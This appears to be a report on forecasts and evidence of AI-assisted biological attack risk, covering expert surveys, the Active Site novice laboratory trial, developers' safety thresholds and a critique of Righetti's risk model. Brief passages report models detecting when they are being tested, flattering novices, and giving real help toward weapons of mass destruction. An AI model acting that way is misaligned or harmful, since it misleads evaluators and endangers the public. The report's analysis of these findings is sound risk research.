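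Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a score can depend on a single event. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5 percent chance within ten years, and generalists gave it 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If war had come by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, −ln *f* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) when it doesn't, because forecasters then score very badly if they give a tiny probability to a catastrophe that occurs. Their own scale was too coarse for this, since it went up in steps of 10 percentage points and 65 percent of all answers were zero.

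### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters generally put the risk of biological catastrophe lower than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1 percent and the specialists' was 0.85 percent, so the disagreement was about catastrophes caused by people. The questions ran to 2100, so nobody will know for a long time which group was more accurate.

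The Forecasting Research Institute then asked directly about AI in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios for what large language models could do, and under various safeguards. Fifty-nine percent of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had doctorates. The organisers recruited some of the experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who are already worried, so the sample has some of the same weakness as Lugar's.

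| Scenario | Experts' median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row include measures to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check both customers and orders. The experts estimated that AI would add 0.95 percentage points to the risk in that scenario, and that the safeguards would cut that increase to 0.1 points. The result is encouraging, but no one has tested it, and it assumes that the safeguards work and that the rules apply in all the major economies.

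The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Half of all untrained people being able to make a dangerous virus sounds far worse than an AI model doing well on a test, yet the experts gave the test result the higher figure. Sampling error may explain the difference, since each median comes from only 46 people. The experts may also have taken the test result as a sign of many other abilities not mentioned in the question.

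Righetti's model of lone attackers gives a sevenfold increase in risk. His figures are similar to these but don't independently confirm them, because he co-authored the survey and drew on a forecasting survey that the institute helped to run.

### The condition that had already been met

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. AI had probably also achieved a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

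Taken literally, this means that the experts' median estimate should now be 1.5 percent. The 0.3 percent is a mixture, like the one of an old rate and a new one, of the risk with the condition and the risk without it. Someone who says 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI matches the virologists can't believe that this has more than a 20 percent chance of happening, because 20 percent of 1.5 is already 0.3. If they give it a 10 percent chance, they must put the risk without it at about 0.17 percent. Once it has happened, only the 1.5 remains. (Medians taken across a group need not fit together this exactly.)

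But the experts had assumed that matching the virologists would be a remarkable feat for AI. AI did it years earlier than they expected, which has two possible explanations, and the conditional forecast gives no way to choose between them. AI might be progressing faster than they thought, in which case 1.5 percent could even be too low. Or the test might be easier than they thought, and a poor guide to what AI can do for an attacker.

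A later survey suggests that forecasters leaned towards the second. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a study in which the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although the definition was slightly wider because it also counted epidemics that caused a trillion dollars of damage. They were a different sample, and some may not have known about the test result, but there is no sign of the fivefold rise that the earlier answers implied.

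The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Two people at opposite ends of that range would disagree about nearly any policy, so quoting only the median misleadingly suggests agreement.

The definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so the median forecast of 0.3 percent covers more than terrorism. The base rate therefore depends on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, a question Rees and Pinker also faced. If it did, the past 80 years contain at least one such epidemic, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9 percent a year, six times the median forecast. If it did not, and no other case counts, the same method gives 0.6 percent. Forecasters may disagree about the risk in 2028 partly because they disagree about how Covid-19 began.

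### A forecast that could be scored quickly

The later survey was mainly meant to predict the results of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The figures below are the share of novices who would complete all three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
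| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

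Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. Those who made both mistakes probably assumed that good answers would lead to successful laboratory work more readily than they did in this trial, rather than simply being too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI.

After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, and moving towards a group's average increases agreement whether or not the average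 is right.

The institute also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. Their median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and 1.3 percent if half succeeded with AI.

### What conditional forecasts add

A reader can't tell from a single figure, such as 0.3 percent, how to revise it when the news changes. Conditional forecasts show which news would matter to the forecasters and how much. The forecasters said that a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the risk, so they think that most of what prevents an epidemic is something else, perhaps the difficulty of the later steps or the small number of people who want to cause one. Conditional forecasts also commit people in advance, because someone who said in 2025 that a fivefold gain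 would double the risk can't easily dismiss such a gain when it arrives.

It is much harder to find out whether the figures are accurate. If the condition never comes about, the forecast can't be tested. If it does, nobody can observe the same year without it, so the increase that the experts attributed to AI can't be measured directly. The event is also so rare that one year's outcome is very little evidence of whether the forecast was accurate.

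| Score (lower is better) | Forecast of 0.3% | Forecast of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, no epidemic | 0.000009 | 0.000225 |
| Brier, epidemic | 0.994 | 0.970 |
| Logarithmic, no epidemic | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Logarithmic, epidemic | 5.8 | 4.2 |

If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the lower forecast will score better, but by too little to show that it was the better forecast. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, although both forecasters considered one very unlikely.

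Only forecasts of trials and test scores can show within a year or two which forecasters are accurate. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated its trial, 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. A much higher figure in either year would mean that they had again misjudged the pace of AI, this time in laboratory work.

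## What trials and tests show about AI assistance in 2025 and 2026

The virology test and the laboratory trial that surprised forecasters both used models from 2025. To judge whether AI has given would-be attackers a capability jump, a forecaster has to compare them with newer results, some of which resemble a real attack much more closely than others. Written and computer-based tests resemble an attack least. In laboratory trials, volunteers do real work, but the tasks are harmless and the organisers supply the equipment. Developers' safety assessments combine tests and trials with the company's own judgement. Records of what extremists and scientists have done with AI come closest to an attack, but very few exist.

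### Written and computer-based tests

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in the spring of 2025. Its questions are about laboratory work that has gone wrong and are meant to test knowledge that people normally gain through practice. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert virologists scored 22.2 percent on average. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

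This result is less alarming than it sounds. Experts got no credit for a question if they misjudged even one of its statements. They had at most 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not ask colleagues, while a virologist with a real problem can spend weeks on it.

The comparison also left out novices, who might not know what to ask a model or when to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with mid-2025 AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks on a computer.

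| | Virology test | Test on human pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts, internet only | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |

Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

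The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them. On one virology task, the organisers gave every novice the key scientific paper, and those with AI did no better than those without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the novices no longer had to search for information, where AI would have helped most.

Earlier trials had found much smaller gains from AI assistance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two paper exercises in which people worked on hypothetical biological attacks. OpenAI found at most a mild gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants, too small to be statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between plans made with AI and plans made without it.

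Anthropic got a different result with its Claude 4 models, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire biological weapons, and those with Claude scored higher and made fewer serious errors. The three trials used different tasks and scoring, so they cannot show whether AI improved suddenly or steadily between them.

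AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, can now do some of this work themselves, without a novice carrying it out. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, which included designing DNA fragments and writing code for laboratory robots. In follow-up experiments, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA correctly.

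Agents are much worse at deciding what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (September 2026), in *LabBench*, tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. But the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, and another choice might sometimes have been as good.

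OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, points out that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. Tests built from the charts and images in published papers may miss these.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests.

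The five tasks were harmless but together modelled the work of producing a virus. Three of them made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence.

AI seems to have helped people make more progress, but not finish all the work. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

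After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes both AI lowering the chance of success and AI more than doubling it. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all.

### Why the trial leaves the question open

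The organisers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Far fewer did, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could therefore change the result. The trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

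The trial does count against very large effects. A standard 95 percent interval calculated from the nine completions runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Doubling the 6.6 percent rate falls just inside that range. The ten-point gain in Righetti's main scenario falls outside it, which suggests that mid-2025 models had not yet brought that scenario about. (Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors, so his model and the trial are not fully independent.)

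The participants' work was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made the work harder. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because newer models and specialised biology tools make fewer errors.

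A smaller trial has the same problem, but worse. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a harmless task with bacteria. Four of the five with AI succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group half the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably improved both groups' results.

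As of early November 2026, no team appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Cost is part of the reason, but so is the time a trial takes. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for one well-known written test. The trial also took four people more than a year, long enough for developers to release several new models.

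### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Many specialists think it is the main reason that a novice with good instructions would still fail. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the primary barrier for an untrained person. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Singaporean account of Australian reporting from October 2026, the security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro says that having the recipe is still different from being able to carry it out, though he thinks AI is weakening the barrier of expertise. The Active Site participants offer some support for the importance of tacit knowledge, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

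In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier has produced false reassurance. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and conclude that most of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

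Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that models can already guide a motivated user to develop biological weapons. The bomber is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and explosives, unlike pathogens, do not have to be kept alive. The researchers also did the questioning themselves, and they could recognise a good answer. A novice might have asked worse questions or misunderstood the replies.

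In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak make a more careful case by separating the skills that the term covers. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial supports them on basic skills. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the organisers had expected that task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

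Transcripts from the trial show that some of the failures were unrelated to manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined one of the core tasks, in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, a step that required only a computer.

| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
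| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing the right materials. Only 21 percent of those 56 went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 41 percent of those who chose correctly succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

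If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The actual number would probably have been lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Of the 29 who did choose correctly, 17 still failed, so better advice would not have removed every obstacle.

Both sides can therefore be partly right, but they still disagree about expert judgement. Jia and colleagues accept that novices' lack of it is a real barrier, but think a dangerous outcome may not require it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme is evidence against them if Leitenberg is right that its staff could not tell that their material was useless. AI might supply this judgement. Jasper Götting, who worked on the virology test, suggests in Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because nobody can hold all the pieces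 in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. The weak results on choosing the next experiment suggest that models cannot yet exercise such judgement reliably.

Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help show whether the main obstacle was wrong advice or a lack of practical skill. The share of the AI group that completes the core sequence should rise well above 6 percent if it was wrong advice, but barely change if it was a lack of skill.

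### What developers have concluded

Developers must decide how to release a model long before anyone could run a year-long trial with it, so several of their decisions are precautionary. Anthropic's 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. In 2025, after the more favourable planning trial, the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

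OpenAI reserves its "High" level in biology for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It first applied the level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Transformer reports that in December OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of that ability.

| Developer and model | Determination | Basis |
|---|---|---|
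| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | ASL-3 protections | Precaution: the company could not rule out help to people with basic training |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as "High" | Precaution: no definitive evidence |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 protections | The model's "demonstrated capabilities" |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Below the CB-2 threshold | The company's judgement about novel weapons |

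The 2026 decisions include stronger claims about what the models can do. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. For estimating the risk from states and trained teams, the statement about well-resourced actors matters more than the threshold judgment.

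These assessments have weaknesses that outsiders cannot easily correct. According to Transformer, models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their answers may not reflect what they can do. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in evaluations of Opus 4.6 translates into the real world. It also said it had limited understanding of the people who might misuse its models, partly because governments restrict the relevant information.

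Expert testers at Google and Anthropic found that models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices, for example by flattering them or leaving out detail. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The novice trials therefore leave out the people who may gain most from current models.

### What extremists and scientists have done with AI

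The best evidence that terrorists have used AI for operations, though not for CBRN weapons, comes from Juelich's 2026 interviews with former members of Boko Haram. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that Islamic State members gave the group in-person AI training. Novices in both the written tests and the laboratory trial struggled to get the best out of the models, and such training could reduce that difficulty. The interviews do not show whether AI made Boko Haram's attacks more successful.

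Indian police investigated an alleged ricin plot in 2025, apparently the one that led to the Gujarat arrest. Digi24 reports that a doctor and others allegedly asked chatbots about the toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. The plot would have counted as an attempt with or without AI.

Other users already had scientific training. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. All involved research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and one user had links to a military research institute. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to judge because scientists developing vaccines often use the same methods, so the evidence does not establish the weapons attempts claimed in the headline. The cases show that trained scientists think current models are useful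 for such work, which fits Lentzos's concern about organisations that already have laboratories.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

A test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism suggests that many AI models do not refuse to help, so refusals may not fully explain why records of use are sparse. The group asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. According to Bergen, 15 provided information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. An attacker needs only one model that answers, so the least careful developers matter more than the average. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models'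 safeguards. Neither result shows that a terrorist could act on the answers.

### Which part of the risk each kind of evidence informs

The risk depends on the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm they would cause. Nearly all the trials and tests concern the chance of success, and each covers only some of the steps.

| Evidence | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
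| Written and computer-based tests | Nothing | Planning, design and troubleshooting | Very little |
| Laboratory trials | Nothing | Practical work by novices who already have materials | Nothing |
| Developers' assessments | Very little | Whether a model could help novices or experts | A little, through thresholds for novel weapons |
| Observed use | Whether people with violent aims turn to AI | Very little, since outcomes are rarely known | Nothing so far |
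| Tests of what models will answer | Nothing | How easily an attacker could get help | Very little |

There is good evidence of a capability jump in written and computer-based work. The evidence for practical laboratory work is weak and comes from studies of models that are now more than a year old. A forecaster could reasonably raise the estimated chance of completing the planning steps a great deal and the chance of completing the laboratory work only a little, with a wide margin of uncertainty for what 2026 models might do.

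Biology trials that recruit volunteers through advertisements cannot show how many people would attempt an attack if it became easier. Developers' account records and intelligence files are better evidence, but outsiders see only the cases that companies and governments choose to publish.

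## From AI capability to an annual risk of biological attack

Suppose a trial found that AI enabled ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a virus. To work out how much more likely this made an epidemic, a government would also need estimates of how many such graduates there are, how many of them want to start an epidemic, and what would happen if one tried. Righetti attempted these estimates in the 2025 model that produced the rates of 0.15 and 1.05 percent a year.

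The model covers attacks by one to five people who act for no state or organisation and use a virus that spreads from person to person. It leaves out states, larger groups like Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax. He therefore thinks his results are probably a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these abilities. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

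The calculation multiplies six factors:

*A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D* = expected deaths per year

*A* is the number of people, *L* the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and *O* the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* the number of deaths if it does. The product of the first five factors is the annual probability of an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and others who could afford the equipment.

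### People and laboratory skill

The number of people has the best evidence behind it. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti counts only about 16 years' worth, because fewer were awarded in the past and old skills go out of date. He assumes that 60 percent of these graduates could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he rounds up and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with other estimates. Similar steps give 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

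Laboratory skill is much more contested. *L* is the chance that someone with a working laboratory and no police to avoid could make a virus about as complex as influenza. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed, and his sources differ almost as much.

| Source | Biology PhDs | Science graduates |
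|---|---|---|
| Twelve experts in a 2024 study | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| The 2025 forecasting survey | About 11% | About 1% |
| Error rates in other skilled work | About 13% | About 0.02% |
| Value in the model | 20% | 1% |

The error-rate method gives very different answers depending on the comparison. If a task takes 100 actions and a trained person gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. If it takes 14 stages and people make mistakes as often as surgeons do, about 3 percent of the time, the chance is 65 percent. Using the accident rate of glider pilots gives 97 percent. Righetti uses these figures only as a sanity check, but a range this wide would rule out few estimates.

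In the survey, a science graduate's median chance of success rose from 0.8 percent after three months of work to 7 percent after a year. Few people would keep working for a year, but those who did would account for 63 percent of the predicted successes.

### Practical obstacles

*O* covers obstacles such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. It applies only to people who have already shown they can do the laboratory work, who are probably more capable and determined than average.

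Righetti uses other difficult crimes to estimate how often attackers would overcome these obstacles. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated, high-value robberies, which he takes as an upper limit because professional thieves have more resources than lone attackers. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, 2 injured the target, which he takes as a lower limit because presidents are well protected. About a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe killed someone. He settles on a success rate of 65 percent for biology PhDs and 26 percent for everyone else.

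His figures for this factor are inconsistent. The summary table gives 67, 33 and 33 percent as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the main text shows they are success rates. Using them as labelled barely changes the calculated risk before AI assistance, but raises the risk after it from 1.4 to 2.4 percent a year. Elsewhere he writes that he raised the figure for novices to 50 percent, but that figure is in neither table.

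### How many people would try

*R* is the number of people who would put at least a month of effort into an attack in a given year. The evidence for it varies greatly, and the main text and the appendix often differ. The table gives attempts per million people per year.

| Evidence | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| Plots to kill an American president | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
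| Extreme beliefs, and how often believers turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Survey, science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | 0.1 |
| Survey, biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | 10 |
| Overall estimate | 0.3 for PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates, 0.01 for others | 0.001 |

Righetti counts about two people in the past 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon. In the main text, he divides this by 200 million person-years to get 0.01 per million person-years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years would be 600 million person-years, which gives 0.003 per million.

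The main text's rate of 32 assassination plots per 400 million person-years looks like a slip and is about 30 times too high. The United States had an average of about 175 million adults over almost 80 years, or roughly 14 billion person-years. Dividing 32 plots by that total gives about one plot per 400 million person-years, which is the appendix's figure.

Righetti estimates the rate from beliefs by multiplying the number of people whose ideology could justify an epidemic by the share of extremists who act violently on other causes. He considers this a lower bound because not every attacker has an ideology. He treats the survey as an upper bound because some answers seemed absurd, such as two that put the share of would-be attackers at one in a thousand.

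The value Righetti chose for science graduates, 0.03, is high compared with most of his own evidence. It is twice the American rate of public mass shootings, about one per 66 million adults a year, although he thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. The comparison is imperfect because failed attempts to make a virus, unlike mass shootings, would often stay hidden. If hidden attempts outnumbered public ones by thirty to one, as some specialists suspect for ricin, that would explain the gap between 0.001 and 0.03, but Righetti does not derive his figure this way.

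The estimated risk depends heavily on this choice. With the appendix's value of 0.001 for everyone except biology PhDs, and the same doubling after AI assistance, the annual risk would rise only from 0.12 to 0.30 percent.

### Escalation and deaths

For *E*, Righetti multiplies a 40 percent chance that a virus already known to science could start an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker would pick such a virus, and an 80 percent chance that the outbreak would then take hold. The product is 16 percent, which he rounds to 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 40 percent. He withholds much of the reasoning because it could help attackers. Withholding it seems right, but most readers therefore cannot check *E*, and the final answer is directly proportional to it.

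He estimates deaths from natural epidemics, for which there is much more data. His average is 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on very rare events. Most of his sources imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million, but this falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

### Multiplying the factors

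For biology PhDs before AI assistance, the summary table's values give

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percent a year

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus in a three-month trial, and that it also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the values he changes.

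| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Epidemic risk per year, before | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Epidemic risk per year, after | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% |
| Share of total risk, before | 70% | 23% | 8% |
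| Share of total risk, after | 18% | 63% | 19% |

With AI assistance, the total annual risk rises from about 0.17 percent to 1.4 percent. Measures aimed at trained biologists would address most of the risk before AI assistance, but less than a fifth of it afterwards. Most of the remaining risk would come from science graduates who could not have made a virus before.

Practical success stays the same in the model, although one of the two developments concerns planning. Righetti assumes that better plans would help, but that the people who got past the laboratory stage with AI assistance would be less able than those who did so before, and that the two effects would roughly cancel out. All the added risk therefore comes from laboratory success and intent. Without the assumed doubling of intent among people who don't have biology PhDs, the total after AI assistance would be about 0.8 percent.

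In another scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find a virus more likely to cause a severe epidemic. He raises *E* to 30 percent and average deaths to 10 million. The annual risk in his simulation rises only a little further, to 1.3 percent, but his estimate of expected deaths nearly quadruples, from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### Why the simulation gives 0.15 and 1.05 percent

Righetti's main estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median, or middle result, is 0.15 percent before AI assistance and 1.05 percent after it. The 90 percent intervals, which exclude the lowest and highest 5 percent of results, are 0.02 to 1.4 percent before and 0.15 to 12.75 percent after.

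Most of the difference from 0.17 and 1.4 percent comes from rounding and inconsistency in the summary table. The main text has slightly lower values for practical success and for the least trained group's laboratory success before AI. Multiplying those values gives 0.15 and 1.1 percent.

The two methods may not agree exactly even with consistent inputs, because some of his single values are closer to averages than to medians. For example, his range for the laboratory success of biology PhDs is 5 to 50 percent. If that range is lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), its median is about 16 percent and its average about 20 percent. Using 20 percent as the single value makes the product higher than the simulated median.

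Adding the groups together has the opposite effect. The three groups' median chances of a successful release are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 percent a year, which add up to 0.5 percent, but Righetti gives about 1 percent for the total. An unusually high draw in any one group is enough to make the total high, so the median of the total is greater than the sum of the medians.

The interval is wide because the factors are uncertain. For biology PhDs alone, the estimate ranges from 0.0002 percent a year with every factor at its lowest value to 24 percent with every factor at its highest. Such combinations are very rare if the factors vary independently. But if Righetti has underestimated intent in one group, he has probably underestimated it in the others too. His model leaves out correlations of this kind, so his intervals are probably too narrow.

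### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates.

| | Risk before AI | Risk after AI | Deaths per year, before | Deaths per year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3) | 2,000 | 8,000 |
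| The six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01–1) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3) | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The abstract on GovAI's website, where Righetti gives the risk as 0.1 and 0.6 percent, has the same figures as the reviewers' medians.

The reviewers' agreement with Righetti only weakly confirms his figures. They read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, so his figures may have anchored theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters because they had given good answers in its 2025 survey, which Righetti had already used as evidence for laboratory skill, practical success and intent. The reviewers and the model therefore share much of their evidence.

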